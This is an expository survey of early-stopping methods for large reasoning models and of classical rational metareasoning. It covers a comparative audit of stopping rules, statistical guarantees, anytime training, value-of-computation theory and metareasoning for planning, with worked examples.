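Developers usually test their own methods with their own models and settings, so the results are hard to compare. In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues published *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit that tested ten methods on the same runs. It covered five models and eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and factual accuracy.

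Each model first answered every question with up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers stored the whole run. They then replayed it from the beginning, giving each method only the reasoning up to each scheduled progress check and, if the method needed one, a trial answer. When a method signaled a stop, the model wrote a final answer from the partial reasoning. Since the methods only determine where the reasoning ends, each would stop at the same point in a live run. Replaying the same reasoning for every method also means that differences between them can't come from one getting better reasoning by chance.

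The token count for each method included the reasoning, the final answer, and everything the model generated for trial answers and other checks. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues forced the model to answer at twelve fixed budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens. They used these answers to build a hindsight oracle, which uses the answer key to pick the smallest budget that gives a correct answer to each question.

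They also defined an efficiency score. For each of 1,000 accuracy targets between the no-reasoning level and the oracle's, they found how many tokens per question the oracle and the method had to allow before enough questions had correct answers. If the oracle needed 1,000 and the method 2,500, the method scored 0.4 on that target. It scored zero on targets it never reached, and the final score is the average. These are some of the results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics and science:

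| Method | What it watches | Accuracy | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | the answer key | 0.894 | – |
| Full reasoning | nothing | 0.824 | – |
| Statistical Early Exit | uncertainty during the reasoning | 0.824 | 0.191 |
| PUMA | repetition, then trial answers | 0.799 | 0.278 |
| DEER | confidence in a trial answer | 0.773 | 0.381 |
| Answer Convergence | ten matching trial answers | 0.741 | 0.289 |
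| Thought Calibration | internal states | 0.661 | 0.216 |
| TERMINATOR | internal states | 0.450 | 0.089 |
| No reasoning | nothing | 0.381 | – |

Statistical Early Exit matched the accuracy of full reasoning largely because it seldom stopped early, and so it saved few tokens. DEER had the best efficiency score but lost five percentage points of accuracy. TERMINATOR usually stopped far too soon and did only a little better than no reasoning.

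The audit's setup probably explains part of the large difference between its result for TERMINATOR and the developers' own. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for their models. They labelled the stopping points by forcing answers rather than by having another model read the reasoning, and they used only mathematics problems, whereas Nagle and colleagues had trained theirs on mathematics, science and programming. Even so, a method that works only when its original training is closely repeated is difficult to use on new models.

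Chance may also inflate the oracle's lead over full reasoning, because the oracle gets credit if any of twelve forced answers is right, and the model generates those answers with some randomness. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being right, the oracle would get credit 72% of the time. No real stopping rule could match that, because it would have to choose one answer without information about which answers were right.

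The methods did worse outside mathematics and science. In programming, the best efficiency score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. The first 20 tokens of a program are mostly standard opening lines, so a short trial answer shows little about whether the solution works. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for these trials and left out the methods that need complete trial answers, since each answer would be a whole program. On factual questions, DEER lowered the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to 0.465, below the 0.524 it reached without reasoning.

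Most failures came from stopping too early, but stopping late could also do harm. When one method produced a correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers other methods produced later in the same run. The share that were wrong ranged from 0.83%, for gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, to 20.59%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on a hallucination benchmark. For gpt-oss-20b, the share was below 4% on all three mathematics benchmarks but 13% on graduate-level science questions.

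Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the model may give different answers from the same reasoning. To check, the researchers cut runs at random points and generated eight answers at each. The average drop from an earlier cut to a later one was still 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain. In one run, the model judged two options on a multiple-choice question to be correct, then thought of an exception involving trade secrets and settled on the wrong one.

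The largest model in the audit has about 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the audit's figures may not apply to them. The random-cut tests covered only some of the models and questions. The audit counted tokens rather than time. It also assumed that the computer can keep the model's intermediate calculations in memory, so that a trial answer never requires processing the earlier reasoning again.

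### Being right now and being right in the end

Whether to continue depends on two probabilities, which *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls the commitment and the verdict. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer is correct if the controller stops it now, and the verdict is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only if the commitment is higher than the verdict.

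Many researchers train a program to predict only whether a run will end with a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a prediction can't determine when to stop, however accurate it is. An accurate prediction already accounts for everything the model is likely to do next, so on average its next value equals its current one, whether further reasoning helps or harms.

The proof compares two runs whose forecasts both stay at 50% until the answer is final. Partway through, a forced answer would be right 75% of the time in the first run and 25% in the second. The controller should stop the first run and continue the second, but it can't distinguish them by their forecasts.

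If tokens have a price, the value of continuing is

verdict − commitment − price per token × expected number of further tokens

Suppose the commitment is 0.80, the verdict is 0.84, and the model is likely to reason for another 3,000 tokens. If each thousand tokens must raise accuracy by 0.02 to be worthwhile, the net value of continuing is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The controller should stop, even though more reasoning would probably improve the answer.

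Zhou and colleagues estimated the difference between the two probabilities for a small DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. They found 379 points where a forced answer was correct and let the model continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer all four times. A few problems accounted for most of the losses.

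The researchers then inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and that the answer was some wrong value. Immediately afterwards, only 32% of forced answers were correct, but when the model continued, it finished with the right answer 94% of the time. A forced answer can therefore be wrong even when the model would have corrected it by continuing, and some of the reversals in the audit may be of this kind.

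There is another reason why long reasoning can look harmful. Researchers often plot accuracy against token budget for the runs still in progress at each budget, and the curve often falls. But easy problems tend to finish early, so the runs left at high budgets are mostly attempts at hard problems. An example with invented numbers follows 100 runs that are still going at 2,000 tokens:

| | Number of runs | Correct if stopped at 2,000 tokens | Correct if stopped at 4,000 tokens |
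|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that finish before 4,000 tokens | 50 | 45 | – |
| Runs that are still going at 4,000 tokens | 50 | 25 | 30 |

Accuracy among runs in progress falls from 70% at 2,000 tokens to 60% at 4,000 only because 45 correct runs left the group in between. The 50 runs that kept going improved from 50% to 60%.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of changes in the answers from the effect of changes in which runs were still unfinished, using eleven combinations of model, benchmark and settings. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes in the answers raised accuracy by 20.0 points, but changes in which runs were unfinished lowered it by 24.4. The answers improved on average in all eleven combinations, although the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the one test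 with a much longer limit of 16,384 tokens.

This leaves a stopping rule little room to improve accuracy. An oracle that used the answer key to stop each run at its best point improved accuracy by 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion one, while saving 39% of tokens. The main benefit of early stopping on mathematics is therefore that it saves tokens. The audit's higher reversal rates on science and factual questions suggest that accuracy could improve more there, but Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and science olympiad problems.

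### Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

Every method that saves tokens will sometimes stop on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected. Dong and colleagues call a question lost when this happens, and they offer a way to limit how many questions a service loses. The operator has the model reason to the end on questions with known answers and records forced answers along the way. These records show how many questions any proposed stopping rule would have lost.

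A static budget stops every run at the same length. LearnStop, a learned rule, instead forces up to 14 trial answers per run and estimates the chance that stopping is safe. It bases this estimate on the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence, the agreement between answers and the frequency of words like "wait". During training, stopping counts as safe if the trial answer is right or if full reasoning would have been wrong anyway. The rule thus learns from a comparison between stopping and continuing, which a forecast of the final answer alone can't provide.

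The next step, a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test, uses a separate set of questions. It tests the candidates of each type in order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and stops at the first that fails. A candidate passes if it loses so few questions that a rule with an unacceptable loss rate would be unlikely to do as well. If the operator wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of questions are lost, the procedure tests each type at 97.5% confidence, so that the 95% holds for both types together. A candidate then passes only if it loses at most five of 250 test questions (2%), or none of 99. The operator uses the passing candidate that needs the least computation.

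Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, static budgets saved 20.5% of tokens on average and LearnStop saved 22.7%. The results varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved 50.6% on primary-school arithmetic, compared with 33.6% for a static budget, but it saved 19.2% on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, compared with 33.4%. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement, did worse than a static budget in 13 of the 15 cases. A fixed stopping time had also been hard to beat in some of the motion-planning tests.

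The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed the problem each time, but that requires new questions with known answers.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule that needs no such questions. The controller makes the model give a trial answer after every paragraph and counts how many answers in a row match. It then compares this count, called stability, with the count's slow-moving average.

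The rule works like a series of bets in which an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on stability being above its average. If stability has no real tendency to rise, the gambler can't expect to profit, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 10 units to one in ten. The controller stops when the gambler reaches 10 units, or 100 units if the operator wants that chance limited to one in a hundred. If each winning bet multiplied the money by 1.3, reaching 10 units would take nine wins in a row. The limit applies to the whole run, so checking after every paragraph doesn't weaken it.

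A second gambler bets that stability is falling. If this gambler reaches its target before the first one does, the controller gives up on the question and passes it to a fallback. This saves tokens on problems the model is unlikely to solve.

Lee and colleagues compared their rule with Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds using problems with known answers (50 in this comparison). They tested three models on four sets of mathematics problems. With at most half the tokens of full reasoning, their rule averaged 57% accuracy and the best version of Conformal Thinking averaged 44%. When neither method was allowed to give up on a question, the averages were 57% and 55%.

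The theorem limits false alarms about stability but doesn't limit wrong answers. If a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, stability rises, so the controller stops with that answer without violating the guarantee. An operator who needs to limit errors still has to calibrate with known answers.

A guarantee can instead apply to the decision to submit an answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) lets the model work within a strict token limit, then uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit it. Calibration limits the average rate of wrong submissions.

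### Training models to answer at any budget

Developers can train a model so that stopping it at any point does less damage, instead of finding a better place to stop. Ordinary training for reasoning rewards the model only if its final answer is right. Qi and colleagues also force the model to answer at intermediate budgets and reward it for each correct answer.

Suppose the budgets are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, all equally likely. A run that has the right answer from 4,000 tokens onward earns three quarters of the maximum reward, while one that reaches it only at 8,000 earns a quarter. Ordinary training would reward them equally. The intermediate rewards also show roughly which part of the reasoning led to the answer, so training can reinforce that part more strongly.

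Reasoning well and answering from incomplete reasoning are separate skills, and Qi and colleagues train them separately. They tested their method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 40,000 mathematics problems. The resulting model was more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way at every budget up to 8,000 tokens. However, a version rewarded only at the full budget also beat ordinary training at every budget, so some of the gain came from other improvements in the training, such as practice at answering from partial reasoning.

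*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) has the same objective. It criticises the earlier method for drawing training budgets from a fixed distribution and for judging separately for each budget whether a reward is better than expected.

Other researchers reward reasoning according to how much it contributes. According to *Reasoning as Compression* (2026), penalizing a model for every token is a poor way to shorten its reasoning. The paper calls this a "flat tax" because the penalty is the same for essential steps and filler. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a step credit if it raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *REChart* (2026), which trains models to edit charts, stops each run at a random budget and makes the model answer once with the last segment of reasoning and once without it. The segment's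 reward is the difference in quality between the two answers.

These rewards measure something close to the value of computation. Like the myopic rule, they can undervalue a necessary preparatory step. Setting up an equation, for example, may receive little or no reward because the right answer may not become more likely until the model solves the equation.

### Which classical properties hold

Reasoning models can be interrupted at any point and will still produce some answer. They are also easy to suspend and resume. In the experiments of *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), with budgets of up to 128,000 tokens, the program stores a forced answer and lets the run continue. But inserting the marker meant to end the reasoning doesn't always end it. In the audit, nearly half the answers that Qwen3.5-4B gave after very early cuts contained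 words like "wait" or other signs that it was still working on the problem. This almost never happened with gpt-oss-20b.

Monotonicity holds on average but not in individual runs. The usual remedy is to keep the best answer so far, but this requires a way to tell which answer is best. Voting is one possible substitute. Zhou and colleagues tried a rule based on voting among the answers the model was forced to give at successive checkpoints. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 77.3% for full reasoning. It also used more tokens. A likely reason is that early answers are often wrong and a vote gives them weight.

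Qi and colleagues assume monotonicity only for an ideal model that always extracts the best answer from its reasoning. Real models don't do this, because the quality of an answer isn't directly recognizable. Confidence and agreement are indirect signs that an answer is correct, and their reliability varies with the model and the subject. Programming is a partial exception because a controller could run a program on test cases, but only after the whole program had been generated.

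Judging the quality of the reasoning from the answer is even harder. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score how well the remaining reasoning supported each answer. Even among correct answers, runs stopped early scored lower on average than full reasoning in nearly every comparison. This matters if people rely on the reasoning to check the answer.

Monitoring can add little computation if answers are short and the service can reuse its earlier calculations. Dong and colleagues found that under these conditions, forcing an answer at every checkpoint added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the number of reasoning tokens with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Without reuse, the controller has to resend the question and all the reasoning so far for each trial answer, and once more to resume the run.

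On Allen's problem, a controller that forces six answers and stops at 768 tokens generates 796 tokens in total, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. But if the question is 50 tokens long and each resent token counts as a quarter of a generated one, the controller's total under Dong and colleagues' formula is equivalent to about 1,766 generated tokens, so monitoring adds far more computation than it saves. The total for a single cut at 512 tokens would be equivalent to about 658.

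Fewer checks don't necessarily save time either. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) built a controller for multiple-choice questions that decides separately whether to start reasoning, when to request a trial answer and whether to accept it. It took 5.1 seconds per question with 84.4% accuracy, while always reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens took 9.4 seconds with 85.6%. They also compared learned timing for the requests with a fixed schedule. Learned timing led to fewer requests but took longer overall, because waiting for a promising moment can let the model keep reasoning after it could have stopped.

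## Choosing which computation to run next

A controller that only decides when to stop leaves the order of the work to the algorithm. To also choose which computation to run next, a controller needs an estimate of how much each one is likely to improve the final decision.

The decision analyst J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good both suggested in 1968 that such estimates could guide computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned the idea into a working method. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) treats each step of a search as a decision, like an action in the world. A step has value only through its effect on the action the agent finally takes, so a step that could not change that action is worth nothing, however much the agent would learn from it.

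### Three routes

Suppose a driver can take one of three routes. Route A takes exactly 10 minutes. Route B takes between 8 and 16 minutes and route C between 11 and 15, with every time in each range equally likely. A driver who knows nothing more should take A, because B averages 12 minutes and C averages 13.

The driver could first find out B's true time from a traffic report. There is a one-in-four chance that it is below 10 minutes, and in those cases B saves 1 minute on average. Otherwise the driver takes A as before. The expected saving is therefore

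0.25 × 1 = 0.25 minutes

or 15 seconds, so B is worth checking if that takes less than 15 seconds. C can't take less than 11 minutes. Learning its true time saves nothing, so it is never worth checking.

If each check takes 20 seconds, checking B has a net value of −5 seconds and checking C has a net value of −20, so the driver should leave at once on A. If each check takes 5 seconds, the driver should check B, skip C because it can't beat A, and leave on the faster of A and B. Either way, the driver stops when no remaining computation has a positive net value. A controller that chooses computations by their net value therefore needs no separate stopping rule.

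Uncertainty alone doesn't make a route worth checking. A route that might take anything from 10 to 40 minutes would be the most uncertain, but no result could justify giving up A. The current favourite can also be worth checking if its time is uncertain. If A took between 7 and 13 minutes, there would be a one-in-six chance that it was slower than B's average of 12. Switching to B in those cases would save half a minute on average, so checking A would be worth about 5 seconds.

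### Treating each computation as the last

The exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might compute afterwards. To avoid working this out, Russell and Wefald make the single-step assumption and value each computation as though the agent will act immediately after it. This is the myopic rule applied to several possible computations.

In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, Liu (1999) summarises further assumptions from the book *Do the Right Thing*. The controller compares individual computation steps, not whole sequences of them. The utility lost by computing depends only on how long the computation takes, not on which action the agent then chooses. Each computation affects only certain parts of the agent's reasoning, in known ways. In the simplest case, it changes the estimated value of only one action.

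The single-step assumption can make a controller stop too soon. Suppose route B has two halves, each equally likely to take 4 or 8 minutes, and the driver can check them one at a time. If one half turns out to take 4 minutes, B's expected time falls from 12 minutes to 10, the same as A's. If it takes 8 minutes, B looks worse than before. Neither result gives the driver a reason to switch, so the single-step estimate of either check's value is zero. But both halves have a one-in-four chance of being quick, in which case B saves 2 minutes. It is therefore worthwhile to check one half, and then the other if the first is quick, as long as each check takes less than 20 seconds.

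A controller can also make an error when two routes cross the same bridge. A queue there delays both equally, so finding out about it shouldn't change the choice between them. A controller that adds the delay to only one route will overestimate the value of checking the bridge.

Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general," but it worked well in their program for the board game Othello. The program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, and each computation adds positions to the tree and evaluates them. It keeps running the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, then plays the move that looks best. It skips any position whose value could not change the choice of move. Alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, also skips positions that can't affect the result, but it examines all the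 others to a fixed depth. Russell and Wefald's program beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation formula, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

That program evaluated all the replies to a move together. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990, describes an improved version that evaluates them one at a time. Since the opponent will choose the strongest reply, any unexamined reply might show that a promising move is bad. If each of five unexamined replies has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The program averages over such possibilities to estimate the value of one more evaluation.

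The new version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent. Against a program that looked two moves ahead, each side won eight games, and the new version examined about a fifth as many positions. Both matches were short, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent estimating the value of each computation. Russell reduced that time by preparing tables in advance.

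### Computations as moves in a decision process

The errors of looking one step ahead disappear if the controller treats the whole course of its reasoning as a Markov decision process. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define this meta-level decision process as follows:

- The states are the possible sequences of results from the computations so far. Each determines what the agent believes about its options.
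- The actions are the available computations, plus "stop".
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible result of a computation, given the results so far.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected worth of the option that then looks best.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the states directly as beliefs. In that form, the value of a belief state b is

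V(b) = the larger of the reward for stopping and the highest value, over all computations, of −c + Σ Pr(b′ | b, computation) × V(b′), summed over the possible next beliefs b′

This extends Hansen and Zilberstein's calculation for monitoring, which had only one way to continue. The driver can use it to decide whether to check the two halves of route B. If each check takes 10 seconds, the expected number of minutes until arrival is:

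| What the driver knows about B | Leave now | Check a half, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| One half is quick | 10 | 9.17 |
| One half is slow | 10 | 10.17 |
| Nothing | 10 | 9.75 |

The 9.75 minutes in the last row is the 10 seconds for the first check plus the average of 9.17 and 10 minutes, the driver's best times after each of the two results. The driver should therefore check one half, then check the other only if the first is quick.

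Hay and colleagues prove that looking only one step ahead can make the myopic rule stop too early but never too late. Whenever the myopic rule would run a computation, the best policy would also run one, though not necessarily the same one. If the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computation could lead to, stopping is optimal.

They also limit how much computation the best policy uses. On average, the number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing everything about the options would be worth 0.25 minutes and each computation takes 0.01 minutes, the average is at most 25, but a single run can go on much longer. Suppose one option is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds, and the alternative succeeds half the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain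 option repeatedly at a small cost. Whenever it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, it is back where it started, so continuing is worth exactly as much as it was then. Longer runs are increasingly unlikely, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

The computation that is best to run next can also depend on an option that the agent has no need to examine. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option Z has a known value. Finding out the true worth of X or Y costs 0.2. Working backwards gives these expected net results:

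| Worth of Z | Stop now | Check X first | Check Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Checking Y is more useful when Z is worth 1 than when Z is worth 0, because an agent that discovers Y is poor can then switch to something better. A controller that scores each option's priority using only what it knows about that option will therefore sometimes choose the wrong check.

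Exact solutions are rarely practical when there are many options. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which can look many computations ahead but assumes they will all concern the same option. This would solve the problem of B's two halves. In tests with 25 uncertain options, the blinkered policy did much better than the myopic rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

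For the game of Go, they used a rougher estimate of a simulation's value, and only to choose which of the program's own next moves to simulate. They tested it against UCT, a method that favours moves with good average results or few trials so far. UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings from every trial. A Go program gains nothing by winning a simulated game, so it has no reason to avoid simulating a move that has done badly, unless further simulations are unlikely to change its choice. On a 9 × 9 board, the new method won up to 64% of games against UCT. Some of this advantage came from stopping early when a move was easy to choose and saving the simulations for later moves.

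### Decision value and information

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Alexander Tuisov, 2026) restates the theory for any search procedure in which computations matter only through the resources they use and their effect on the final decision. The state is the full record of computations and their results. The agent may have a fixed budget, incur a penalty for each computation, or have to continue until it can prove that its answer is the best. When there is a penalty, the agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive net value, allowing for everything it could usefully compute afterwards.

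Many search methods instead choose the computation expected to give the most information. Tuisov proves that this can be arbitrarily poor. Suppose an agent has to guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can look up one of them. For the first, both answers are equally likely and a wrong guess loses 1 point. For the second, one answer has a 90% probability and a wrong guess loses 100 points. Looking up the first answer gives more information, 1 bit compared with about 0.47, but it saves only half a point on average, while looking up the second saves 10.

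A computation's information gain equals its one-step value when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Information gain can also limit a computation's value in other tasks. If the loss depends only on the quantity the agent is learning about and can't exceed L, the one-step value is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information gain in natural units. For example, if the maximum loss is 10 minutes and the information gain is 0.02 units, the computation can save at most 1 minute on average.

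Tuisov also shows when weighted A*, which extends the partial route with the smallest g + w × h, chooses the most valuable computation. Suppose the agent already has a complete route, extending a partial route would reveal the best way to finish it, and all extensions take the same amount of computation. Suppose also that the total length is g + w × h plus an error with the same distribution for every partial route. Then extending the partial route with the smallest g + w × h gives the largest expected improvement. If h tends to understate differences in the remaining length, w should be greater than one. In practice, extending a route usually reveals only its next few roads, so weighted A* at best approximates choosing by value.

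### Dividing time among problems

Allocating computation isn't easy even when progress can be predicted perfectly. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company that receives the next day's orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes for each city and an anytime algorithm that can improve them. The company knows exactly how much it will save with any amount of computation on each city's routes.

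With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all of them on the third city. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete by reducing the knapsack problem to it. For each item in the knapsack problem, they construct a routing problem. The savings from working on it stay at zero until the time spent equals the item's size, then rise steadily until they equal the item's value. Choosing which routing problems to spend time on is then as hard as choosing which items to pack. The routing problems don't depend on each other's results, unlike the algorithms in Zilberstein's proof about compilation.

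If every problem has diminishing returns, the difficulty disappears, because Dean and Boddy's method of allotting time in small slices works. But many algorithms make no progress during setup, and some start improving faster again when they switch to a different kind of improvement. Moderately sized cases are also manageable despite the proof. For three cities and 300 one-minute steps, a program can find the best way to divide each total amount of time between two cities, then add the third, using fewer than 50,000 additions.

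Uncertain results make the choice harder in a different way. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, or not dig and receive 1 point:

| Site | Chance of metal | Points if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B, silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C, copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Finding nothing gives 0 points. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. Otherwise it should test for copper. The best second test depends on the result of the first, and the number of plans that branch on test results grows quickly with the number of sites. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one simple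 test.

### A planner that decides when to think

In these examples, the agent finishes thinking before it acts. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) considers agents that alternate between thinking and acting, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the agent either runs its planner for one cycle or takes the action its current plan recommends. Thinking carries its own penalty and can change the agent's situation, as when a drone drifts in the wind while it plans.

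Lin and colleagues model the choice of which computation to run next as a Markov decision process whose states combine the agent's situation with its planner's internal state. They prove that solving this process takes at most polynomially longer than solving the original planning problem. However, constructing the process can require running the planner to the end, in which case the agent might as well solve the original problem. The agent would also need to know in advance how the planner will progress, and deciding how long to spend making this choice is a further problem of the same kind.

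They therefore assume that the agent will never think again after the present step, although it repeats the comparison at every step and so can think more than once. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, lowers the bounds as it works, and recommends the action with the lowest bound. To predict the effect of another cycle, the controller assumes that each bound will fall by no more than it did in the last cycle. In the more successful version, it assumes that all the bounds will fall by the same fraction of their last drop, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely.

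For example, suppose action 1 has a bound of 50, which fell by 4 in the last cycle, and action 2 has a bound of 53, which fell by 12. If the next drops are a fraction r of the last ones, the new bounds will be 50 − 4r and 53 − 12r. Action 2 becomes the better choice if r is above 0.375, which has a probability of 62.5%. Being able to switch lowers the expected cost by about 1.6. The agent should think for another cycle if that costs less than 1.6 and doesn't move it somewhere worse. If no value of r could change the recommended action, the estimated benefit would be zero, as in Russell and Wefald's principle.

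Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds, each a grid of 100 × 100 cells with winds that push the agent around. The starting policy left much more room for improvement in some worlds than in others:

| World | Expected cost of the starting policy | Expected cost of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays still while thinking, various thinking costs | 1,089 | 104 |
| Agent stays still while thinking, various acting costs | 767 | 68 |
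| Thinking and acting are very costly at the start | 979 | 114 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, with few ways back | 251 | 66 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, with more ways back | 119 | 66 |

The best policy's costs do not include the thinking needed to find it. When the agent stayed still while thinking, the controller did better at every combination of costs than rules that had the agent think for a fixed number of cycles at the start or with a fixed probability at each step. The best settings for those rules changed with the costs. When the starting cell was very costly, the agent soon left it and did most of its thinking elsewhere.

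The controller did poorly in the world with few ways back to the goal, where thinking for one to three cycles at the start was close to optimal. In an unfamiliar cell, the controller had no record of how the bounds had changed, so it always thought for at least one cycle. During that time, the wind could push the agent into another unfamiliar cell, where the controller would again think for at least one cycle. The controller performed much better when there were more ways back.

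Looking several cycles ahead did not help, because prediction errors accumulated. In Svegliato and colleagues' tests of stopping rules, looking further ahead greatly reduced losses, but those controllers only had to predict the quality of a single answer.

In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) point out another weakness of assuming that the agent will never think again. A robot crossing a radioactive area should do its planning where radiation is low, so that it can cross the dangerous parts without pausing. Lin and colleagues' controller considers how dangerous it is to think in the present location but can't plan to wait for a safer one. Budd and colleagues extend their earlier reinforcement-learning controller so that it learns when and where to plan, as well as which planner settings to use. The extended controller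 outperformed several others on two families of simulated problems.

### What the designer supplies

All these methods choose what to compute, but the designer normally supplies the states, actions and effects. Russell's program starts with the rules of Othello, and Lin and colleagues' planner starts with a complete Markov decision process. Tuisov's framework allows one computation to make others available. A game or route search can produce positions that nobody listed in advance, but they follow from moves and effects already in the representation. Budd and colleagues assume that the planner has an accurate model of its environment, and note that most earlier work on metareasoning for planning does the same.

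In the three-route example, C is not worth checking because the driver believes that it takes at least 11 minutes. Even if a new tunnel has cut the journey to 7 minutes, a driver who still believes this will calculate that checking C is worth nothing. The driver also can't estimate the value of checking a fourth route that is missing from the description until something adds it.

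## What stopping rules assume about the problem

Stopping rules set how long to work on a problem as someone has described it. They normally can't determine whether the description leaves out something important, such as a new tunnel that a driver doesn't know about, or includes far too much.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, make a broader version of this criticism. According to them, standard accounts of planning in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence start from a complete representation of the task and save effort by limiting the search for actions. These accounts generally assume that the representation is fixed. Ho and colleagues don't discuss the control of anytime algorithms by name, but the criticism can be applied to it in four parts:

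- Someone supplies the description of the problem before the controller starts.
- The controller measures quality within that description.
- The performance profile comes from runs on descriptions of the same kind.
- The description stays the same during the run.

In most of the literature, someone supplies the description of the problem. Hansen and Zilberstein's controller decides when to check on the algorithm and when to stop it, but it cannot change the problem the algorithm is solving. Little research covers descriptions that may be wrong. Budd and colleagues call metareasoning with an uncertain model "largely an open problem", and the one recent attempt they cite works only for small bandit problems.

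Quality is also usually measured within the description, by comparing the cost of the current answer with the cost of the best answer to the problem as described. Anytime weighted A* can likewise prove that a route is the shortest on the map, but if the map shows a road wrongly, the route may not be the shortest in reality. Hansen and Zilberstein do recognise that when an algorithm produces an abstract plan, a controller may be unable to predict how much more planning the agent will need to fill in the details as it acts. The quality of such a plan depends partly on facts that the abstraction omits.

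Performance profiles depend on how the problem is described, because changing the representation usually changes how fast an algorithm improves its solution. Svegliato and colleagues add that designers have to build profiles from the problems they expect, which may differ from the ones the system encounters. Their controller needs no profile because it fits a curve to the current run. But if the description changed halfway through, the controller would be using progress on one problem to predict progress on another.

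The claim that the description never changes is the weakest of the four. Hansen and Zilberstein allow the value of an answer to depend on a changing environment, as in intensive care, but the controller can respond only to conditions that the designer listed in advance, such as a change from calm to urgent.

### A missing roadblock and too many features

Suppose a driver's map omits a roadblock. On the map, route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 14, but A really takes 25. The driver starts with a familiar route of 18 minutes, and the search finds B first and then A. Leaving aside the time spent searching, the results are:

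| When the driver stops searching | Route taken | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Familiar route | 18 | 18 |
| After finding B | B | 14 | 14 |
| After finding A | A | 10 | 25 |

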